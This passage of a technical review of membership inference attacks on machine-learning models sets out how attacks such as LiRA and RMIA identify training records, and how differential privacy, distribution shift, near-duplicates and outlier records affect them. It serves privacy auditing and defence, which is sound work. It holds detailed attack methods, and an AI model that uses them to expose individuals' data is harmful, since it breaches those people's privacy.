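| Noise multiplier | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Limit on attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 54.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 60.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 74.7% |

Reducing the noise multiplier to 0.5 in the original example removes nearly all the protection. The version of the formula meant for high leakage then gives a limit of 99.3%. More steps per epoch lower the limit but make each batch smaller, so the noise is larger relative to the gradients.

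The formula somewhat overestimates the noise needed. Ertan and van Dijk also found an exact expression for the limit, which a computer can evaluate in seconds. To keep the advantage below 0.10 with 100 steps per epoch and 10 epochs, the formula gives a noise multiplier of 1.74 and the exact expression gives 1.43. Using the lower noise raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points across their four kinds of model.

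At the lower noise, these training runs had an ε of about 1, with δ = 0.00001. The inequality with ε limits attack accuracy to 73%, while the direct calculation for the same runs limits it to 55%. The direct calculation also lowers the limit on the accuracy gap from 46 points to 10. The inequality gives looser limits because it has to hold for every procedure with the same privacy guarantee, including ones that leak much more than DP-SGD.

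ε limits confident identification of members more strictly than a limit on advantage does. An advantage limit of 0.10 would by itself allow an attack to find 10.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A sharper calculation by Ertan and van Dijk lowers this to 0.9%, while an ε of 1 allows about 0.3%. A developer needs both limits to know the average and the worst leakage.

Differentially private training greatly reduced the accuracy of image networks trained from scratch. With the membership inference advantage capped at 0.10, they averaged only 40.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the undefended networks in most of the earlier experiments exceeded 75%. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, did much better under the same cap, with 87.5% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive and 90.1% at sorting news by topic. It had already learned most of what it needed from public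 text, so it depended less on the noisy training. The privacy guarantee covers only the data used in the noisy training, not the public text.

### Why weak guarantees often work

Companies often deploy differential privacy with an ε of 7 or more. Such a guarantee does not rule out nearly perfect attacks, yet the attacks that researchers have tried often fail at these values. Lowy and colleagues give two reasons. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other training record, which real attackers rarely do, and it must hold for the worst possible dataset, which real datasets seldom resemble.

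Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some condition, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who knows the status of every other patient can subtract them from the total, and has an advantage of up to 0.38 in working out whether one more patient with the condition is in the data. If the attacker instead knows only that the count of other patients with the condition varies with a standard deviation of 5, that uncertainty has the same effect as extra noise. It raises the total standard deviation to 5.1 and lowers the best advantage to about 0.08.

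Lowy and colleagues make this idea precise with a measure called practical membership privacy. The attacker knows a pool of records and that the developer trained on a random half of it, but not which half. For every record in the pool, the average probability of any outcome over the halves that contain the record may differ by a factor of at most e^ε̃ from the average over the halves that don't. The attacker can then guess whether a record was used with an accuracy of at most 1 / (1 + e^−ε̃). The value of ε̃ is never larger than the ε of differential privacy, and can be much smaller. Most tests of LiRA use a very similar attacker, with each model trained on a random half of a pool.

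They calculated both values for a procedure that privately picks a central point for six data points from a list of candidates:

| Data | ε | Practical value ε̃ | Limit on the practical attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-dimensional data | 28.5 | 2.14 | 89% |
| Five-dimensional data with two extreme outliers | 10 | 0.12 | 53% |

The large reduction for data with outliers is surprising, since unusual records are normally the easiest to identify. Lowy and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows all the other records can identify an outlier by its effect, but an attacker who is unsure of the others can't tell which records caused that effect. When the points were very similar, the practical value approached zero, because replacing one point hardly changed the result.

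These simulations were much simpler than training a neural network. Lowy and colleagues used only six points in the first set because the calculation takes exponentially longer as the dataset grows. The second set used 100 records, but the procedure only averaged them and added noise. The results show that ε can greatly overstate the practical risk, but a developer can't use them to work out what risk remains at ε = 8 for a particular network. An attacker's uncertainty can also shrink as more information is released, so the practical values, unlike ε, can't safely be added up over several releases. Lowy and colleagues therefore don't recommend their measure as a replacement for differential privacy.

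DP-SGD can work as a practical defence even with too little noise to provide a useful guarantee. Brännvall trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a noise multiplier of 0.01, which gives an ε of over a million. The share of members that the best attack found at a 1% false-positive rate still fell from 15.6% to 4.9%, while test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.6%. On location records, the share fell from 15.3% to 8.4%, and accuracy from 66.4% to 64.6%. However, Kaya and colleagues found that a large distance-to-confident gap could remain in models trained without a useful guarantee.

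### Tests on classifiers

Brännvall also trained classifiers with a noise multiplier of 1, which gives an ε between about 6 and 9. The attacks were LiRA, two refinements of LiRA, and RMIA. Each used 64 shadow models that had also trained with DP-SGD, so the attacker knew about the defence. The table gives results without and with DP-SGD, using the most successful attack in each case:

| Data | ε | Test accuracy | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
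|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7 | 76.1% → 54.1% | 77.6% → 52.6% | 15.6% → 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.1 | 40.0% → 9.0% | 74.4% → 52.2% | 9.3% → 1.2% |
| Location records | 8.9 | 66.4% → 7.1% | 82.5% → 53.5% | 15.3% → 1.5% |
| Shopping records | 5.7 | 89.6% → 77.3% | 55.3% → 52.2% | 2.1% → 1.2% |

The attacks did little better than guessing, which would find 1% of members at this false-positive rate. The formal guarantee is far weaker, since even at the smallest ε in the table, 5.7, it would allow an attack to find over 99% of members.

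Most of these results are less impressive once the lost accuracy is considered. The CIFAR-100 and location models had learned too little for an attack to find much. The shopping model remained useful, but it leaked little even without differentially private training. The CIFAR-10 model is the best evidence of substantial protection in a model that still worked, but it lost 22 percentage points of accuracy.

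For the image models, the full loss of accuracy is larger than the table shows. DP-SGD requires a separate gradient for each record, so Brännvall replaced batch normalisation in all the image models, including those trained without noise. This change accounted for most of a further loss of 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 27.5 points on CIFAR-100, compared with the ordinary models in the same study.

RMIA was the most successful attack on all four datasets under DP-SGD. On the location records, its AUC was 53.5%, while LiRA's was 51.1%. The noise that DP-SGD adds leaves too little signal for LiRA to estimate its bell curves well. A developer who tested only with LiRA would have found less of the remaining leakage than RMIA did.

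### Tests on diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise. Do and Alabi developed an attack on these models that combines an estimate of how far the model's reconstruction of an image lies from the original with an estimate of how many similar training images surround that image. The second estimate helps the attack recognise non-members that the model reconstructs well only because they resemble many members.

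They tested this attack and four earlier ones on models trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. No person appeared among both the members and the non-members, so an attack couldn't succeed or fail because the model had seen other pictures of the same person. Without DP-SGD, the attacks had AUCs between 75.4% and 86.9%, and found between 10.2% and 22.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 or 10, every AUC was between 48.1% and 52.9%, and no attack found more than 1.8% of members at the same false-positive rate.

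The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Do and Alabi's claim that DP-SGD is a complete defence against these attacks. Leakage did not rise consistently with ε, which they attribute to a signal too weak for a test of this size to measure. With so few images, the test could also miss a small number of exposed records. They do not report the quality of the images the private models produced. DP-SGD needs a lot of noise to protect a dataset of only 1,000 images, and a model that had learned almost nothing from them would resist attacks equally well.

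### The NIST genomics challenge

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a challenge using federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own data and share only their models with a central server. Four clients trained networks to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the server and colluded with one client, but could only query the other clients' models. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that performed best overall.

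The attack combines several weak signals:

1. Train seven different attack classifiers on the target's outputs, using records that may be members and records that are certainly not.
2. For each record, collect the seven classifiers' scores and the target model's loss.
3. Train a final classifier on these eight numbers, using the colluding client's data, for which the attacker knows the true answers.
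4. Adjust the final classifier to each of the other clients using known non-members.

The organisers tested attacks on 73 records. The attacker had to name the client that had trained on each record or say that none had, so random answers would be right about 26% of the time. A separate test on the colluding client's model measured confident identification, comparing the combined attack with a simplified version of LiRA that estimated non-members' losses from outside records instead of training shadow models.

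| Measure | No privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack, accuracy on the 73 records | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Combined attack, members found at 1% FPR | 46.2% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Simplified LiRA, members found at 1% FPR | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Model accuracy in a separate simulation | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

At ε = 10, neither attack identified members better than guessing, but the models never settled at a good solution and were nearly useless at choosing among the four colours (about 25% accuracy by chance). At ε = 200, the models remained fairly accurate, but the combined attack still found members that the simplified LiRA missed completely. Anyone who tested only the simplified LiRA at that false-positive rate would have wrongly concluded that ε = 200 stopped all confident identification.

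These numbers are uncertain because the tests were very small. The colluding client had 13 members and 103 non-members, so 30.8% is four members. At ε = 200, the combined attack's lead over the next best entry (28.8%) on the 73 challenge records was small enough to be chance. The accuracy figures come from simulated federated training, not from the models under attack. The private networks also used a different normalisation method and optimiser, so noise and clipping may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

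The data were also unusually easy to memorise because there were over a thousand gene variants for every record. The challenge trained its models for 100 epochs on these small datasets, which encouraged overfitting. With more records and shorter training, an ε between 10 and 200 might offer a better compromise, but the challenge did not test this.

### A failed attack and a limit on all attacks

Ertan and van Dijk attacked two very different models trained with DP-SGD and compared the results with the limits they had calculated.

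The first experiment used pairs of image networks trained on CIFAR-10 that were identical except that one also trained on a picture of a cat labelled as a deer. The wrong label should make this record easy to detect. Across 150 pairs, the attack was right 51.3% of the time, below the exact limit on its accuracy of 53.9%. Adding the record raised the network's score for the wrong label in 97 of the 150 pairs, so it did leave a trace. But the score's standard deviation across runs was 62 times the record's average effect, so an attacker who sees only one network can't separate that effect from the variation between runs.

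They then built a linear model designed to preserve as much evidence as possible. The target record's gradient points in the same direction at every step, so its effects add up instead of getting lost in later training. After E epochs, the record has moved the weights by a distance of E × C. The noise from all the steps has a standard deviation of σC√(EM) in that direction. The shift divided by the spread is therefore

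√(E/M) / σ

With 125 epochs, 128 steps per epoch and a noise multiplier of 5.04, this is 0.196, and the best attack on the final model is right 53.9% of the time. The measured results were close to these predictions:

| Model | Noise multiplier | Limit from the formula | Exact limit | Best attack on this model | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 1.74 | 55.0% | 53.9% | unknown | 51.3% |
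| Linear model | 5.04 | 55.0% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Linear model | 1.56 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% | 61.3% |

The linear model is artificial, but it proves that some models trained with DP-SGD leak almost as much as the mathematical limit allows. Nobody knows the best attack on the image network, so a better one might exceed 51.3%, but none can exceed 53.9% on average over training runs.

For this image network, the measured attack accuracy is less than three percentage points from the exact limit. For the location model that Brännvall trained with an ε of 8.9, the best attack's AUC was only 53.5%, but the guarantee allows an attack accuracy of up to 99.99%. Calculating a limit directly from the noise and the number of steps might narrow that gap considerably. Without such a calculation, almost all the evidence that the location model protects its members comes from the failure of the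 four attacks tried on it.

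## Related records and shifted data

The limit that ε places on membership inference assumes that the training runs being compared differ in a single record, and that members and non-members come from the same population. Real data often violate both assumptions. One patient may have ten scans in the training data, and an attacker may compare patients of the hospital that trained the model with patients from elsewhere.

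### Ten photographs of one person

Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 1 on data that include ten photographs of the same woman. If the attacker asks about one photograph, and the other nine are in the data either way, the limit for ε = 1 still applies. But an attacker who asks whether the woman is in the data at all is comparing training on ten photographs with training on none. Differential privacy covers that comparison only in steps, removing one photograph at a time. With δ = 0, the probability of any outcome satisfies

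P(ten photographs) ≤ e^ε × P(nine) ≤ e^(2ε) × P(eight) ≤ … ≤ e^(10ε) × P(none)

For a person with k records, the guarantee therefore weakens from ε to kε, a rule known as group privacy. At ε = 1 per record, it has these effects:

| Records from one person | ε for the person | Greatest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9999 |

The allowance δ grows even faster, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). For ten records at ε = 1, the factor is about 12,800, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.13.

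The rule describes the worst case, and more precise calculations for DP-SGD give smaller values. But near-identical photographs come close to the worst case because their gradients point the same way. With a noise multiplier of 1, ten clipped gradients in the same direction can move the sum in one training step by ten standard deviations of the noise, compared with one for a single gradient. The best attack on that sum is then almost always right.

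### Protecting the person instead of the record

User-level privacy changes the definition so that adjacent datasets differ in all of one person's records. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways to achieve it. One keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to DP-SGD to hide k records at once. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, changes the training step:

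1. Draw a batch of people instead of a batch of records.
2. For each person, average the gradients of several of their records.
3. Clip each person's average, add up the results, add noise and update the weights.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on 240,173 Enron emails. The median sender had written two of them, and the most prolific had written 5,049. With an ordinary ε of 1 per email, the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of emails would give the median sender an ε of 2 and the most prolific sender an ε of 5,049.

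The table shows how much the first method degrades the model's performance, measured by perplexity on other emails. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

| Emails kept per sender | No privacy | ε = 8 per sender | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
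| 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Keeping more emails per sender gives the model more to learn from but requires more noise. At ε = 8 the extra emails improved results despite the noise, but at ε = 1 keeping five per sender worked better than keeping ten. User-wise DP-SGD raised perplexity by a similar amount, to 34.0 at ε = 1 and 29.9 at ε = 8. Perplexity rose much less on book summaries, where Chua and colleagues protected each book as a unit. With ten records per book, it rose from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

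User-level privacy does not cover records that are related across people, such as the genomes of two sisters. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for any data, related or not, but it does not establish how much one sister's record reveals about the other. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that the original guarantees are meaningful only for independent records. Under stricter definitions, including group, dependent and inferential privacy, the noise depends on how strongly the records are correlated, so a developer who uses them has to make assumptions about those correlations.

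### Near-duplicates of a record

Related records can also make a non-member look like a member. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models under four conditions: with or without a given record, and with or without near-duplicates of it. Standard tests compare only the two conditions without near-duplicates.

Researchers took 200 news articles, each with several slightly different versions, and adapted 128 language models of 2.8 billion parameters to different selections of them. They set LiRA's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of absent articles as training data when no other version was in the training data. When another version was present, the rate was 99.7%. For Wikipedia passages and a smaller model, the rate rose from 1.4% to 81%.

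Even a few near-duplicates can greatly inflate an audit's false-positive rate. Suppose one in ten of the articles left out of training has a near-duplicate in the training data, and the test flags 99.7% of those articles and 1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9% instead of the intended 1%.

Removing duplicates from the training data did not prevent false accusations. Liu and colleagues deleted articles whose five-token sequences overlapped by 80% or more, then retrained. Versions with overlaps between 50% and 80% still led to false accusations in 92% to 99% of cases, against an intended rate of 5%. Paraphrases led to false accusations in only 10% of cases, so the effect here came mostly from shared wording.

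In image classifiers, near-duplicates also made the exact record harder to detect. When eight altered copies of a vulnerable CIFAR-10 image were in the training data, the AUC for detecting the image itself fell from about 78% to 56%. In language models, however, an auditor who knew that near-duplicates of the Wikipedia passages were present could still identify the exact passage almost perfectly.

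Differential privacy gives a guarantee of ε for whether the exact article was in the data, given that its other versions were, because the datasets being compared differ by one record. The guarantee weakens to kε for whether any of k versions was in the data, because those datasets can differ by k records.

### Members from one hospital

Membership can also depend on where a record comes from. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, replaced the usual game with one for several populations, such as the patients of different hospitals:

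1. The challenger picks one population at random, draws n training records from it and trains a model.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the attacker gets a training record; on tails, a record from one of the other populations.
3. The attacker knows what each population looks like, but not which one the challenger picked, and must answer "member" or "non-member".

Every population is equally likely to have supplied the training data, so the attacker can only guess which one did until they have the model and can work it out. The one-record limit no longer applies, because a different population would have changed every training record. In the extreme case, where each population consists of copies of a single record, the guarantee weakens to nε for n training records. With 10,000 records, an ε of 0.01 becomes 100.

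The practical guarantee of Lowy and colleagues does not help here either, because it assumes that the developer trained on a random half of one known pool.

Humphries and colleagues tested the effect on small networks trained with differential privacy. They used the loss-threshold attack and, where they had enough data, the shadow-model attack, without adapting either to the differences between populations. As a control, they pooled the members and non-members, split them again at random and repeated the test.

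| Members | Non-members | Result with differentially private training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 census records from one set of clusters | 10,000 from another set | Advantage close to 1 from ε = 1 upwards |
| 2,000 criminal-justice records from one set of clusters | 2,000 from another set | Advantage of about 1 at ε = 10 |
| 303 heart patients from Cleveland | 617 from three other hospitals | Clearly above the control |
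| 10,000 hospital records from one Texas health region | 10,000 from other regions | Modest rise above the control |
| 10,000 census records prepared by one research group | 10,000 prepared by another | Far above the control, even at small ε |

The first result most clearly exceeds the usual limit, which is 0.46 at ε = 1. It is also the most artificial, because an algorithm had sorted the records into clusters to make the two sets as different as possible. The last result is more worrying in practice. Both sets came from the US census of the 1990s, and the network used only the ten attributes they shared, but differences in how researchers had selected the records still helped the attacks.

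Another experiment shows that the attacks were detecting differences between the members' and non-members' data. Humphries and colleagues trained networks to predict income from census records, hid each person's sex and varied the proportion of men in the training data. The non-members were always half men and half women. A network trained only on women with ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about as much advantage as one trained on a balanced set without differential privacy. For a network trained only on men, the advantage was negative. Women's incomes were easier to predict in these data, so the non-members had lower losses than the members and the attack misclassified many of them as members. Memorisation of individual men would have lowered the members' losses and raised the advantage.

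When Humphries and colleagues held back test records with the same proportion of men as the training data, the networks were about as accurate on them as on the members. A developer who checked only this usual accuracy gap could easily miss that the networks still behaved differently on members than on the wider population.

### Why differential privacy survives this

Differential privacy limits how much a model depends on any one record, but it is not guaranteed to hide what the records have in common. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) describes the aim as revealing population-level insights while preserving each individual's privacy.

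Suppose a Texas health region trains a model on half of its patients, and an attacker answers "member" for anyone who seems to come from that region. If the attacker recognises the region perfectly and all the non-members come from elsewhere, the advantage is 1. If the non-members are the region's other patients, the attacker labels them members too, and the advantage is 0. The attacker has learned where the training data came from, but not which of the region's patients were in it.

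Recognising a patient's region can still harm people. If the model had been trained on all of the region's patients, recognising the region would establish membership. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) argues that a data protection authority approving a release can act on the risk to the people whose data the release uses, but has little control over the broader risk from statistical generalisation. A smaller ε does not prevent a model from learning a pattern that thousands of records share. A developer could train on more varied data or avoid disclosing where the data came from, but neither guarantees protection.

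### Two sources of distance

A difference between a model's outputs on members and non-members can therefore have two sources. Suppose its average confidence in the correct class is 0.92 for members, 0.88 for patients whom the same hospital left out of the training data, and 0.70 for patients of other hospitals. The total difference is

0.92 − 0.70 = (0.92 − 0.88) + (0.88 − 0.70) = 0.04 + 0.18

Training on those particular patients created the first part, 0.04. The second part, 0.18, comes from existing differences between the hospitals' data. An ε of 0.1 limits the first part to at most 0.05 on average over training runs, but doesn't limit the second. In Baluta and colleagues' study, the centroid distance that remained after weight decay also came from training on particular records, since members and non-members were drawn from the same image collections.

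The simplest way to separate the effect of training from differences between datasets is to compare the members with records held back from the same source. When that is impossible, an auditor can repeat the test on a model trained on other data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies this method to models pretrained on many data tables. The second model was not trained on any of the suspected datasets, so any success on it must come from differences between the datasets. If the audit is right 80% of the time on the target model and 70% on the second, only the extra ten points are evidence of training.

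### Beating the attacks without a model

An even simpler check is to train a classifier to tell members from non-members using only the records, without the model, and test it on records it wasn't trained on. This "blind" classifier can do no better than chance if the two groups come from the same distribution, so a better result means that they differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

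Many tests on language models fail this check. The models' training data often have no matching test set, so researchers have to find non-members afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test, takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) extracted the dates mentioned in each article and classed it as a member if none was from 2023 or later. This rule found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published attack. A classifier based on which words appeared in each text found 94.7%.

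Das and colleagues beat the best reported attacks on all eight datasets they examined, including these:

| Test data | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (extracts from books) | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | Members found at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
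| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The differences were sometimes trivial. Project Gutenberg changed a web link in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html" between the dates when the members and non-members were collected. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions had gone through a translation program that never produced certain characters. The dataset was designed so that the two groups matched on average, but a few unusual captions still revealed members. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested image features and found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, possibly for this reason, while most of the other recent text and image tests it examined had severe shifts.

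A blind classifier's success does not rule out leakage from the model. The attack may have detected some real memorisation along with the difference in dates, but the test can't measure how much. *FiMMIA* therefore treats the blind result as the baseline that any attack must beat.

### Language models under matched tests

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds matching groups from models whose training order is public. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used before any given point have the same distribution as those used after it. Wang and colleagues took copies of the Pythia language models saved partway through training, and used earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 49.0% and 50.5%, as expected when the groups match. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters were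 also close to chance, with AUCs between 48.7% and 51.3%. Wang and colleagues note that attacks that pretrain many reference models, and so use much more compute, can succeed where these fail.

Some texts do leak under matched conditions. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. They chose members that matched the non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. Blind classifiers again performed at chance. The best attack had an average AUC of 68%, but results varied widely by kind of text. Attacks that worked reasonably well overall had a mean AUC of 86% on problems from purpose-built mathematics collections and 59% on everything else. How often each text appeared in the training data did not explain the difference.

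When Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, AUCs changed by up to 42 percentage points. On mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 29 points for an attack based on the model's loss and fell by 31 for one that adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses. A mismatch between members and non-members can therefore hide real leakage as well as create a false appearance of it.

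### Defences under data drift

If the data a model meets in use gradually move away from its training data, defences that passed a test with matched groups can appear to fail. Na, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Witnessing Erosion of Membership Inference Defenses*, tested early stopping alone and in combination with dropout, model stacking, adversarial regularisation and MemGuard. They trained each model on ordinary data and then changed only the non-members. For photographs of faces, they trained on people over 20 and used younger people as non-members, or trained on four racial groups and used a fifth. For the other datasets, they altered the scaling of the input values. The table gives the accuracy of an attack that uses the confidence in the correct class, averaged over the five defences:

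| Data | Matched non-members | Shifted non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, shifted by age | 53.2% | 59.0% |
| Faces, shifted by race | 52.4% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1% | 65.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 50.4% | 82.8% |
| Census records | 49.8% | 57.7% |

Na and colleagues conclude that drift makes members more vulnerable whatever the defence, but the models and their members were the same in both columns, so the models had not memorised anything more. The largest rise, on the digits, could be achieved without a model, because the shift changed how the images were scaled. Scaling subtracts a mean μ from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation σ, and the shift added 0.4 to σ. With the usual values for this dataset, a black pixel becomes −0.42 in a training image and −0.18 in a shifted one. Anyone who could see the scaled images could separate the two groups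 perfectly by looking at the background.

The face experiments are more realistic and show that a developer can't rely on falling accuracy as a warning. The age classifier was more accurate on the racial group missing from its training data (70.4%) than on matched faces (66.2%), yet the confidence attack still improved by nearly nine points.

Na and colleagues also proposed a defence, MIAdapt, which retrains MemGuard's simulated attacker on shifted non-members. It lowered the confidence attack's accuracy to 50.2% on the digits and 57.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.6% and 67.5% for the best of the other defences. MIAdapt and MemGuard are both meant to leave the predicted class unchanged, so neither should affect a correctness-only attack. But that attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.5% with MemGuard and 54.2% with MIAdapt, so something else must have differed between the two tests. That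 difference may also explain part of the fall in the confidence attack's accuracy.

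## Exposed records behind low average leakage

Even when a defence brings an attack's average accuracy close to that of guessing, the attacker may still identify a few members almost every time. Most of these records are mislabelled, ambiguous or unlike the rest of the training data, and a model can fit them only by memorising them.

### Why accurate models memorise

Vitaly Feldman set out the main explanation in 2020, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* relies on it. Real data have a long tail, with a few common kinds of record and a great many rare ones. Feldman proved that a classifier trained on such data can't reach the best possible accuracy on new records without memorising some of its training labels.

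Suppose 10% of all images belong to 10,000 rare kinds, each making up one image in 100,000. In a training set of 100,000 images, about 3,700 of these kinds appear exactly once. The other images give little information about the right label for such a kind, so the model has to memorise its single example. Doing so helps the model label new images of these 3,700 kinds, which together make up 3.7% of all images. With ten classes, a model that guessed their labels instead would lose about 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

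During training, a mislabelled image looks the same as a useful image that is the only example of a rare kind. The model tends to memorise both, even though memorising the mislabelled one has no benefit, so a developer who tunes a regulariser for accuracy has a reason to leave much of this memorisation in place.

LiRA can easily identify these records. Suppose a photograph of people carries the label "truck", and a network's confidence in that label is 0.90 if it trained on the photograph and 0.01 if it didn't. On LiRA's scale, the difference is 6.8. For an ordinary photograph of a truck, where training on it raises the network's confidence from 0.98 to 0.99, the difference is 0.7. Yet fifty such mislabelled photographs among 25,000 members would raise the members' average confidence by only 0.2 percentage points.

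### Leverage and residual error

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) gives the formula 2ε²h̄ / (n − p) for linear regression. A record's loss may differ between training with it and without it because its features are unusual (a high population leverage, h̄) or because its label is far from the true line (a large residual error, ε), and the formula multiplies these two effects.

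The table applies this to a model with ten features, where a typical record has an h̄ of about 10. It assumes an n − p of 1,000 and a noise variance of 1. The last two columns follow from the same model and apply to an attacker who knows how predictions vary between training sets.

| Record | h̄ | ε | Difference in loss | Shift ÷ spread | Greatest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
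| Unusual features | 40 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Unexpected label | 10 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Both | 40 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The record with both properties has 36 times the typical difference in loss and six times the typical advantage.

Computing the paper's leverage-based scores for a neural network is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training LiRA's 200 shadow models. On images of blood cells, the 5% of records with the highest scores included 90% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA, compared with 74% for a ranking by training loss. On film reviews, with a fully retrained language model, both rankings found only about 28%. The scores can help a developer decide which records to check first, but they would miss many exposed ones.

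### The privacy onion effect

Deleting the exposed records often exposes another layer of records, which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues named the privacy onion effect in 2022. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* therefore rules out deletion as a defence and suggests using its scores to choose test records or to give some records more protection in training.

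Linear regression shows how this can happen. Without a penalty, the leverages of all the training records add up to the number of features, however many records there are. Deleting some records therefore shares the same total among fewer. Suppose a model has one feature and four training records with squared features of 4, 4, 1 and 1:

| | First record | Second record | Third record | Fourth record |
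|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage with all four | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leverage after deleting the first | – | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Before the deletion, the second record's squared error as a member is 36% of what it would be as a non-member. Afterwards it is 11%, so the record is easier to identify even though it has not changed. Similarly, if a training set contains two photographs of boats on land, each makes the other less unusual, and deleting one leaves the other as the only example of its kind.

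### How an average hides one record

The usual remedy for misleading averages is to report an attack's true-positive rate, the share of members it finds, at a low false-positive rate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that this is still a share of all members. They imagine a "name and shame" defence that announces whether one person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing else. Among 25,000 members, finding that person adds 0.004 percentage points to the true-positive rate. The defence would pass a standard test although that person has no privacy, and it would look safer with a larger dataset.

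To measure how uneven real leakage is, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. They set a separate threshold for every image, so that the LiRA attack wrongly classified it as a member in at most 0.1% of the networks that hadn't trained on it. LiRA then correctly classified the most vulnerable image as a member in 99.9% of the networks that had trained on it. The standard test, which uses one threshold for all images, identified about 4% of members.

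The most vulnerable images included people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. Only a few were extremely exposed. The attack found 63% of the 500 most vulnerable images.

Training 20,000 networks for every defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 artificial test records, called canaries, in the training data. They trained 64 networks per defence, each on the other 49,500 training images and a random half of the canaries. Each network was the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 16 false positives.

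Canaries have to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real records, and they must not make each other less unusual. If five hundred canaries were all images of boats on land, the network would learn that boats can be on land. Images with random wrong labels avoid this problem, because no general pattern predicts the labels. On undefended networks, LiRA was about as successful on these canaries as on the single most vulnerable real image.

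### Five defences under adapted attacks

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences that come without a formal guarantee, tuning those with privacy settings to protect as much as possible while keeping at least 88% test accuracy:

- HAMP trains the network to be less confident, then replaces its confidences with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss raises the training loss again whenever it falls below a set level.
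- SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. A final network then learns to imitate their outputs, using for each image only networks that didn't train on it.
- Data-free distillation trains a teacher on the private images and a generator that produces synthetic ones. The student sees only the synthetic images, with the teacher's outputs as labels.
- Self-supervised learning first trains an encoder, which turns images into lists of features, without any labels. A simple classifier then learns the labels from these features. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

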